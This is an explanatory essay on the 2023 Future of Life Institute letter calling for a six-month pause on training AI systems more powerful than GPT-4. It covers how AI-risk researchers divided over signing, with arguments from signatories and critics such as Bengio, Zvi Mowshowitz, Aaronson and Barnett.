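# How AI safety researchers divided over the 2023 pause letter and calls to halt training

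## What the 2023 letter asked for and whom it divided

The pause letter, titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused.

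Some opponents of the letter thought FLI had exaggerated the danger. But even among people who believed AI could end in catastrophe, some signed the letter and others declined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt instead. By the autumn others were proposing responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stop only if tests show a danger it cannot yet handle.

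### Training runs, compute and GPT-4

A language model starts out as a large collection of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers feed the model a web-sized body of text, have it guess each next word, and adjust the numbers so that its guesses better match the words that really follow. In its announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI also described a second stage, in which human feedback steers the model's behaviour, but it attributed the model's abilities mainly to the first. FLI targeted training and not only release because the model has these abilities once the run ends, whether or not the company sells it.

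Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The training run lasted 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Compute matters to the argument over a pause because it is one of the few things about a future model that anyone can measure in advance, and because models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests.

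Compute is only a loose guide to ability, however. OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word, by extrapolating from models that had used a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well its next model would predict text, but knew much less about what the model would be able to do. FLI had this gap in mind when it wrote of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models".

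GPT-4 was the obvious threshold for a pause in March 2023 because it was the strongest model on the market and had arrived during a commercial race. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* reported that ChatGPT's success had set off this race among the large technology companies; Google had announced its own chatbot, and the Chinese company Baidu said it was working on one.

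People in the field use "frontier model" for a model at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators used "frontier AI" during 2023 for the largest and potentially riskiest models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines the term more strictly, as a model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. The frontier moves under either definition, and it has moved a long way. Lee calculated that by December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

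### The requests

FLI built its case on OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI replied: "We agree. That point is now."

The letter first asked for a pause that would begin immediately, last at least six months, include all key actors, and be "public and verifiable". Fortune (2023) pointed out on 29 March that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that total training compute is a good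 proxy for power, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold. This is workable but depends on companies disclosing their training compute. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, which the group itself labels low-precision.

If the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts were to audit and oversee the result. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It is doubtful that the laboratories could have written such protocols in six months. They did not pause, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023)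 that nobody had yet found a way to guarantee that large language models would behave ethically.

FLI also wanted laboratories to turn their research towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators dedicated to AI. The list of measures was long:

- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
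- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

Under the letter's proposal, companies could keep selling and refining their existing systems. FLI stressed in its FAQ that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4.

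The letter was less clear about how the pause would end. FLI asked for at least six months, but elsewhere in the letter it said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, and it set no date for meeting that condition. In the FAQ it admitted that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and described its central hope more modestly, as a break in which competing companies would coordinate on how to proceed safely. Its favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had suspended experiments met with government experts to prohibit some of them and agree rules for the rest. The restart in that case depended on agreeing the rules, not on a set date. A person could sign the letter as a request for a short break or for a halt of unknown length,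 so two people arguing about it could easily have different proposals in mind.

### Drafting, false names and the count

FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQ, they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, along with the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it.

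Somebody shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and pranksters or opponents added false names to the list. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who opposed the letter. FLI blamed the leak. Guardian reporters blamed weak identity checks, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. Both explanations can be true, since the leak would not have led to false signatures if someone had been checking the list. FLI then tightened its process and vouched for the names at the top.

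Early counts therefore deserve some caution. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March. The best figure with a date is the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own count of 27,565 on 5 May 2023. By September FLI spoke of more than 30,000, and an undated version of its web page for the letter shows 31,810. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a survey of early signatories by two MIT students, reported over 50,000 within two months, which does not fit any of FLI's counts.

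*Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, by staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said that "a pause never materialized" and that the race had intensified. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and if anything had sped up. Epoch AI's estimates support him. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, used more than twice GPT-4's compute, and Grok-3, from Musk's own company xAI, later used about 22 times as much. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause."

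### The people who shared the premise

The puzzling part of the dispute was among people who thought before March 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control to systems more capable than their makers. Many worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, or on AI governance. Their employers were nonprofits such as FLI and MIRI, universities, and the laboratories that FLI was asking to pause training.

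Another set of critics rejected the letter's premise. In its first footnote FLI had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Bender made much the same case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. FLI feared floods of propaganda, the end of all jobs and loss of control. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer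 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worried instead about, respectively, users who trust chatbots too much, power shifting from workers to a few companies, and hackers exploiting the assistants already on sale. They also thought it hopeless to contain a technology whose know-how had already spread, and noted that a model in the class of GPT-3 could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, later rejected the statement about extinction that many of the worried researchers signed in May, arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

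That statement is the best evidence that the worried researchers did agree on something. The Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by that day. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* begins with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Bengio. Next are the heads of the three leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

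Bengio and Russell signed both texts, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. Hinton, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Sutskever signed the May statement but are not among the prominent signatories that FLI listed for the March letter. The wording partly explains the difference. The May sentence contains no measure or deadline and commits nobody to stopping anything, so researchers who wanted every large training run to end that week and heads of companies about to start one could both sign it. People who believed in the danger could still disagree about the pause, because their positions also depended on questions such as what six months would achieve, who would obey, and what would happen when training resumed.

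### Timeline, March to October 2023

- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **22 March:** FLI dated its letter.
- **29 March:** The letter was in the news with more than 1,100 signatures, and TIME published Yudkowsky's essay.
- **31 March:** FLI published its FAQ, and the authors of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper published their reply.
- **12 April:** FLI published a set of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.
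- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.
- **13 September:** The US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of his AI forums with technology executives. The same day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, referred to extinction risk from AI in her annual address.
- **19 September:** Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy.
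- **22 September:** Six months had passed since the date of the letter.
- **25 October:** FLI and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three specific US policies on AI.
- **30 October:** President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, two days before the first global AI Safety Summit opened in Britain.

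## The researchers who signed, and why

The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories from May 2023 includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the text. It also includes five people with close ties to AI safety:

- Max Tegmark, FLI's president
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, of FLI and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and another co-founder of FLI
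- Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up
- Nate Soares, executive director of MIRI

These seven signatures are genuine, but not all of them are independent endorsements. Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna helped found FLI, which wrote the letter, and Soares may have been among the nonprofit heads it consulted.

Krakovna's reasons are unclear. Her signature is notable mainly because she was asking her own employer, DeepMind, to stop, and it was one of the few laboratories in the race. Her colleagues Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar also signed. Nobody from OpenAI had signed when the letter came out, according to *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023); Sam Altman's name appeared on the list only briefly.

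Soares signed the letter although he thought it was too weak. He considered it a step in the right direction but agreed more with the TIME essay by Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that the six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. Leahy, who also signed, did not agree with everything in the letter but thought it was a good reality check.

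The best case for signing was that the letter seemed to ask for little and could do some good even if six months was too short to make AI safe, or the AI companies refused to stop. FLI was asking a handful of them to put off training more powerful models while everybody went on using GPT-4. During the pause, the companies might write some safety rules and learn to cooperate before the stakes rose. If they refused, the public would at least have learned how many experts were worried.

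### Time to write rules

Russell argued that AI companies were moving fast and governments slowly, so the world needed a pause for regulation to catch up (quoted in Sharma, 2025). He spoke of pausing the release of more powerful models as well as their development, which went further than the letter. In a Guardian article on 2 April, he argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023).

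Russell was worried partly by how little anyone knew about the models already on sale. He had asked Sébastien Bubeck, first author on an early study of GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its outputs. Struckman and Kupiec quote Bubeck as answering, "We have no idea."

Simeon Campos, who ran the safety start-up SaferAI, gave Perrigo a similar reason for signing. He argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system when its inventors do not know how it works, what it can do or how to limit its behaviour. Campos wanted time for society to adapt and for researchers to develop different kinds of AI whose safety they could prove mathematically.

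Six months was too short for that. GPT-4's training run had taken about three months, so the pause would have lasted about as long as two such runs, and the companies could have spent it gathering data and preparing the next one. Bengio conceded at FLI's press conference that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an account by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. He expected "more ambitious and more thought-out proposals" to follow. In a blog post about his signature, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he compared the pause to climate policy, where each step in the right direction reduces later damage even if it solves nothing alone.

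This is a reasonable defence of a small first step, but not of the letter's demand for protocols that would ensure AI systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### A first agreement

Many signatories blamed competition among AI companies rather than the people involved. In an interview a month after signing, Tegmark blamed "Moloch", using the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* as a name for the competitive pressures that drive people down destructive paths they never chose. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. The Future of Life Institute guessed in its FAQ that the laboratories also wanted a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going.

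Suppose FLI was right that each company would most like everyone to pause, would tolerate everyone racing, and most fears being the only one to stop. Then the main obstacle is doubt about whether the others will stop, and a short public pause could remove some of it. A company that stops for six months and sees its rivals stop learns that they keep their word. By then the companies would also have agreed how to count compute and who should audit them, and they could use the same arrangements for a longer pause once models became more dangerous. Supporters of the letter wanted to start early so that there would still be time for another attempt if the first went badly.

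The argument fails if a company would prefer to race while its rivals pause. Trusting its rivals to stop would give such a company more reason to continue, so only an outside authority could hold it to the agreement. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed, thought the companies were in this position. He told Struckman and Kupiec that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans at almost any task, would not let researchers or ethicists get in their way. Bengio also doubted that goodwill would be enough. He wrote that the less cautious companies had held the advantage since ChatGPT's release, and he suspected that many people in the industry hoped regulation would remove it. On this view, FLI's fallback, a government moratorium, was the more important of its two requests.

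No laboratory paused, so nobody found out whether a first agreement would have made a second one easier. Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". His explanation is consistent with either distrust of rivals or a desire to beat them, since both would lead a company to keep training.

Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, hoped for something more modest. He told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Companies went on to build larger models, which makes a slowdown hard to believe.

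### Common knowledge

Tallinn had another aim in urging the letter along. He wrote at the time that he hoped, among other things, to create common knowledge that a lot of people, including him, were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4.

Common knowledge is a term from game theory. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everybody in it knows the fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. For AI researchers in early 2023, the argument runs like this:

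1. A researcher is privately worried about the next generation of models. She cannot see what her colleagues think, only that they keep working and say nothing.
2. She takes their silence to mean that they are not worried. If she spoke up alone she might look alarmist, so she stays quiet, and her colleagues draw the same conclusion about her.
3. Private conversations help only a little. Two colleagues who confide in each other still do not know what the rest of the field believes, or how it would react if they went public.
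4. An open letter with hundreds of well-known names, all over the news, removes the doubt. Everybody who reads the list knows that colleagues, employers and politicians are reading it too.
5. The next person to speak can point to Bengio and Russell. Speaking now costs less, so more people do it, and politicians can raise the subject without seeming eccentric.

None of these steps requires a laboratory to pause, which makes this argument the most robust of the reasons for signing. It also explains why so many people signed a request that they expected the companies to refuse. In the post explaining his signature, Bengio called the hope of convincing the technology giants "slim" and wrote that he had signed to alert the public. Gary Marcus told Perrigo that if the corporations would not take the risks seriously enough, "it is important for the rest of us to speak up".

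The argument depends on a credible list of signatures that is long enough to impress people. The false names in the first days weakened the argument, because a reader who doubts the list cannot tell what other readers make of it. Tallinn also expected the letter to reach 100,000 signatures, about three times FLI's highest count.

FLI later stated this purpose openly, writing that its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence "aims to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). It was harder to tell which belief the 2023 letter had made common knowledge, because FLI had put propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation into a single paragraph, and a person could sign out of concern about any one of them.

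### Interviews with early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec tried to find out what the signatories believed. In the spring of 2023 they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, their own university, because they thought these people would be more likely to see the message. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and people without time for an interview could fill in a form.

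Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and nobody the students spoke to was strongly confident that one was realistic. Perilli did not believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some disliked the text, and one person admitted to not having read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact.

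A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Most mentioned job losses. Others worried about convincing falsehoods, phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, AI weapons, and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. Both groups agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and that governments needed to regulate it.

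Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and other critics accused FLI of neglecting many of these worries. The split between the letter's signers and its critics therefore did not match the split between people who feared extinction and people who cared about present harms.

Bengio's position that spring is hard to classify. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his mind. He called it likely that people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, would use these tools in harmful ways. He worried about disinformation and about power concentrating in a few people, companies or countries, and he denied that the letter predicted GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, because he saw distant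 risks as more uncertain and people are suffering now. But he thought AI systems might one day do harm despite their programmers' objectives, and two months later he signed the extinction statement.

The 37 answers are good evidence that some people signed without fearing extinction or expecting a pause, since several said so and the interviewees approved the students' account of their views. They are not enough to estimate what share of all signatories felt that way. Only 37 of the 143 people emailed contributed, so even if all 37 had doubted that a pause would happen, the true share among the 143 could be anywhere from 26 to 100 per cent. Those 143 were early signatories, with extra weight on one university, and FLI had approached many of them personally, so they may have differed from the thousands who signed after seeing the news. Few of the people quoted worked on alignment, so the study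 is a poor guide to the views of safety researchers in particular.

The timing of the interviews is also a problem. The students did them several weeks after the letter came out, when no laboratory had stopped and people could easily say they had never expected a pause. Bengio's post is better evidence on this point because he wrote it soon after signing.

### The signatories' account in September 2023

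Tegmark, FLI's president, has admitted that he never expected an immediate pause. This does not contradict the letter, since people often ask for things they do not expect to get, but researchers deciding whether to sign in March could not have known that he did not expect one.

On 21 September 2023, the day before the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI*, with comments from eight prominent signatories. Most of them judged the letter by the attention it had drawn. Tallinn said he had supported it to make the growing fears of AI experts "known to the world", and he found the response "mindblowing". He said the public, and increasingly the experts, wanted regulation even more than he had realised. Russell had once joked that if aliens emailed to announce their arrival, humanity would send an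 out-of-office reply. After the letter, he said, governments had returned to the office and read the email. Bengio called the alarm of the past six months "the correct reaction".

Marcus was less pleased. He saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained its models on. His complaint helps balance the other assessments, because FLI chose whom to quote and had an interest in calling its letter a success. FLI pointed to congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also put AI on politicians' agendas, independently of the letter.

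In March FLI had asked for an immediate stop, but by then its requests had changed. It wanted governments to register large accumulations of computing power, set up rigorous audits of powerful systems, and license deployment only if developers proved their systems safe, secure and ethical. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, wanted leaders to have the technical and legal means to halt development "when it becomes dangerous". Neither he nor any of the eight signatories asked for a second pause.

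## The researchers who shared the worry and declined to sign

A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement with the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, may have refused, hesitated or never replied. Only a few people who feared advanced AI publicly explained why they would not sign, or why they thought FLI had made a mistake.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these reactions that week in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, said she was not signing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, argued against the letter. Daniel Eth, who works on AI governance, thought FLI had handled it badly but did not seem to oppose it once it was out. Much of this happened on Twitter, and Mowshowitz's short paraphrases are the main record of what Taylor, Aschenbrenner and Eth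 thought, so their full arguments may have been more detailed.

### A ban in all but name

Zvi was pleased with the letter on balance, a judgement he revisited in 2025 in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. His 2023 post did not say whether he had signed. He complained that the letter mixed propaganda and lost jobs with loss of control, problems he thought needed very different approaches. A government can support workers after a machine replaces them, but it may get no second chance if people lose control of a machine more capable than they are.

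The mixture mattered because FLI wanted developers to be confident of positive effects before they built powerful systems. If those effects include jobs, a laboratory has to show that society will gain overall before it trains a model. Zvi doubted that any new technology with wide effects could pass such a test, and he thought FLI was close to asking for a de facto ban without admitting it. He considered a full halt reasonable to want, but thought people who wanted one should say so, as Yudkowsky did.

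Zvi's alternative was to develop a powerful system only once "certain" that people could contain it and that it posed no existential risk. Taken literally, this is also close to a ban, since certainty is harder to reach than confidence. Later in the post, he relaxed the standard to acceptably little risk and a set of highly robust checks.

In an online discussion, another critic declined to sign. They liked the idea of a six-month pause but did not believe that any audit could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the companies paused and then announced protocols that they said met this standard, a signatory who objected that no such protocols existed would have trouble explaining why they had signed a letter asking for them. A supporter answered that FLI had asked for *at least* six months, so anyone who thought the protocols impossible could sign the letter as a call for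 an indefinite pause. The critic accepted the point but still declined because they distrusted what governments would do with a vague new power. The supporter had also conceded much of Zvi's complaint, because their reading turns the letter into a ban for anyone who doubts that the protocols are possible.

Gary Marcus, who had signed, was impatient with talk of bans. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he pointed out that FLI wanted only "a brief pause on one very specific project", and more research, not less. He also wrote that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks, and the interviews with early signatories support this. Neither point addresses Zvi's objection to the burden of proof developers would have to meet before they could resume.

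### Too short to matter

Aschenbrenner did not think a six-month pause would do anything. Zvi agreed that the direct effect would be small, because OpenAI could keep collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it. It could also move the idle chips over to GPT-4, then train GPT-5 half a year later using whatever it had learned. Zvi thought this should also reassure the letter's opponents, because a pause that changes so little cannot do much damage to progress. He still wanted the pause as practice in cooperating.

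"Is it time for a pause?", an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, raised the more worrying possibility that a short pause could do harm by looking like a solution. If the laboratories went straight back to building powerful models after six months, people might conclude that the pause had been for show. The essay favored slowing AI down immediately but expressed no strong opinion about signing the letter. It preferred a standing commitment by laboratories to let outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous abilities.

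This objection depends on how the laboratories would have used the pause. The same essay argued that the pause "could change everything" if it ended with binding standards and good tests. FLI had asked for shared protocols but could not make anyone write them.

### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He did not find extreme caution about AI absurd, and he thought one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. He also reported that many people inside OpenAI had discussed slowing down or even argued forcefully for it.

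But first he wanted the signatories to answer four questions. He gave the answers he expected from people who share Yudkowsky's views, and Zvi replied with his own.

| Aaronson's question | Answer he expected from Yudkowsky's side | Zvi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have paused the printing press, radio or the internet? | No, because AI could become to us what we are to orangutans | No, though parts of the letter invite the comparison |
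| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short but better than nothing | Six weeks would achieve nothing, and nobody would agree to six years |
| How would we know it was safe to resume? | We could explain mathematically why our AI systems will do nothing bad | Very robust checks would show that we are nowhere near the danger |
| Were you mocking GPT as unimpressive until last week? | No, GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive | No, GPT-4 is impressive and future models are the worry |

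Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky's position but considered it consistent. He was confused by signatories who belittled both GPT's abilities and the predictions of catastrophe. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, then GPT-5 ought to be smarter and therefore safer, so companies should keep scaling to improve safety. Marcus, for example, signed the letter and still thought language models unreliable. A signatory with that view could reply that a better model may do more harm if it still makes mistakes, because people will trust it with more.

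The question about six months had puzzled Aaronson until a friend, an academic sceptical of AI doom, explained why he had signed. Researchers had written papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, and GPT-4 made the work obsolete a few months later. They did not want to throw away their next papers too. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough to get papers into academic conferences, which Zvi called far too cynical. But the friend had a serious point, because if companies replace their models faster than researchers can study them, nobody will understand the models on sale.

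Aaronson's question about resuming is the hardest one for the letter. A mathematical explanation of why a system is safe might take decades, if it is possible at all, while robust checks might take a year or two. Two signers could see the same test results six months later and disagree about whether the pause should end.

Aaronson had a more basic reason for not signing. He could not fill in the steps between a GPT-5 training run and the death of everyone on Earth, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity. He ended by inviting readers to convince him to sign.

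### Too early

Barnett thought the letter might do more harm than good, according to a comment under the Planned Obsolescence essay that quotes and summarises his Twitter threads. He argued that OpenAI was ahead of its rivals, and that one clear leader is safer than several closely matched companies because the leader has room to slow down when it approaches something dangerous. A pause in 2023 would use up part of that lead while the models were still fairly harmless, giving OpenAI more reason to cut corners later. He also feared a compute overhang and complained that FLI had offered no clear rule for ending the pause. He could accept a general call to slow down if researchers moved from improving algorithms to working on safety.

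One reader took Barnett to mean that humanity has a fixed budget of delay and should save it for later. Barnett replied that such a budget was only a possibility, and that delaying now might even make it easier to delay again. The correction matters because much of the case for waiting depends on the idea that pausing now uses up the chance to pause later.

Zvi gave three replies:

- Nobody will know with confidence when AI is one step away from being dangerous, so a plan to stop at that moment may fail.
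- If a six-month pause could seriously cut into OpenAI's lead, the lead was not worth much.
- The lead only helps if OpenAI would really give it up for safety when the time came.

Later events support the second reply. Even though nobody paused, Google's Gemini overtook GPT-4 in training compute within nine months of the letter, so OpenAI lost its lead on that measure before it could have served the purpose Barnett had in mind.

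According to Zvi, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, also wrote a document that was largely a point-by-point response to Barnett, and she was leaning towards signing. *AI pause*, a mid-2026 essay that appears to be hers, responds to the same kind of objection. It argues that nobody can stop AI development at the precise second they decide to, and that it would be foolish to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it. It adds that pausing once would show people that pausing is possible.

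Commenters on the essay questioned whether practice always helps. One cited COVID-19, when governments learned a lot from their emergency measures but also created organised opposition to using them again. A first pause could likewise create opposition to later ones if most people came to see it as costly and pointless.

Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause at that point was crying wolf and would make later alarms less credible. If experts demand an emergency stop at GPT-4 and nothing terrible follows, politicians may ignore the same experts when they warn about a model that is dangerous. There was little sign of this in the next two months, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in May, but two months is too short to test a prediction about how people will react to alarms years later.

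Supporters of the letter answered in online discussions that the longer people wait, the more of them will depend on AI for their work and income and resist a pause, which will then take longer to arrange.

### How FLI went about it

Eth thought the petition was a mistake as executed. Judging by Zvi's reply, Eth wanted FLI to first consult the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety researchers belong, even if this took a couple of months longer.

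The unilateralist's curse is a good general argument for consulting people. Suppose ten groups could each publish a letter on behalf of a whole field, and nine think it would backfire. The tenth, the most optimistic and quite possibly wrong, publishes it anyway, and all ten live with the result. Zvi mentioned the curse only to say he was glad people had stopped worrying about it and were speaking up.

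He also had practical objections to a consultation. Asking for feedback is useful, but requiring a community's permission lets it veto anything, and he thought this one had a history of doing very little. Two months was a long time in AI that spring. A draft would leak from the movement's public forums, and opponents would attack it before anyone famous had signed.

FLI's experience partly supports both men. The letter leaked even without a wide consultation, so it would probably have leaked during a longer one too. But the false signatures were avoidable. Participants in the online discussion quickly pointed out that an earlier petition had prevented them by having a person read each name before adding it.

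### Whether to target language models

Taylor declined to sign because she believed that work on large language models would not lead to AGI, and that it made AGI less likely by distracting people from more promising research. On that view, FLI was asking companies to stop work that kept them from building AGI, the real danger. Zvi agreed that anyone who believed this should not want to slow the work down.

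Her premise that language models are a distraction from advanced AI looks much weaker now. Zvi noted that GPT-4's abilities had already made Yudkowsky less sure that language models were off the path to superintelligence. In mid-2026 a commenter on *AI pause* pointed out that AI had solved quite a few open mathematical problems within a couple of months.

Another researcher expected very dangerous AGI eventually and wanted it to arrive as late as possible, but declined to sign. This researcher thought that progress towards AGI depended mostly on new ideas and would depend on scale only later. A company barred from training bigger models would look for ways to get more out of small ones, so a cap on scaling would produce more of the research that brings AGI closer. The researcher saw some value in the letter as a message and as practice, but not enough to outweigh this effect. The objection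 does not depend on language models being a dead end.

Zvi defended targeting large training runs on practical grounds. They are slow and expensive, and they need specialised equipment that few organisations have, so it is possible to watch for them. Building on an existing model takes little more than a laptop and some code. A researcher could accept this argument and still refuse to sign, because a rule that is easy to enforce may push people towards work that is harder to detect.

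### The heads of the laboratories

The pause would mainly have affected OpenAI. The Planned Obsolescence essay observed that almost no other laboratory could train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so most could have agreed while giving up little, but none did. A day after the letter became news, Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that there had been little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google.

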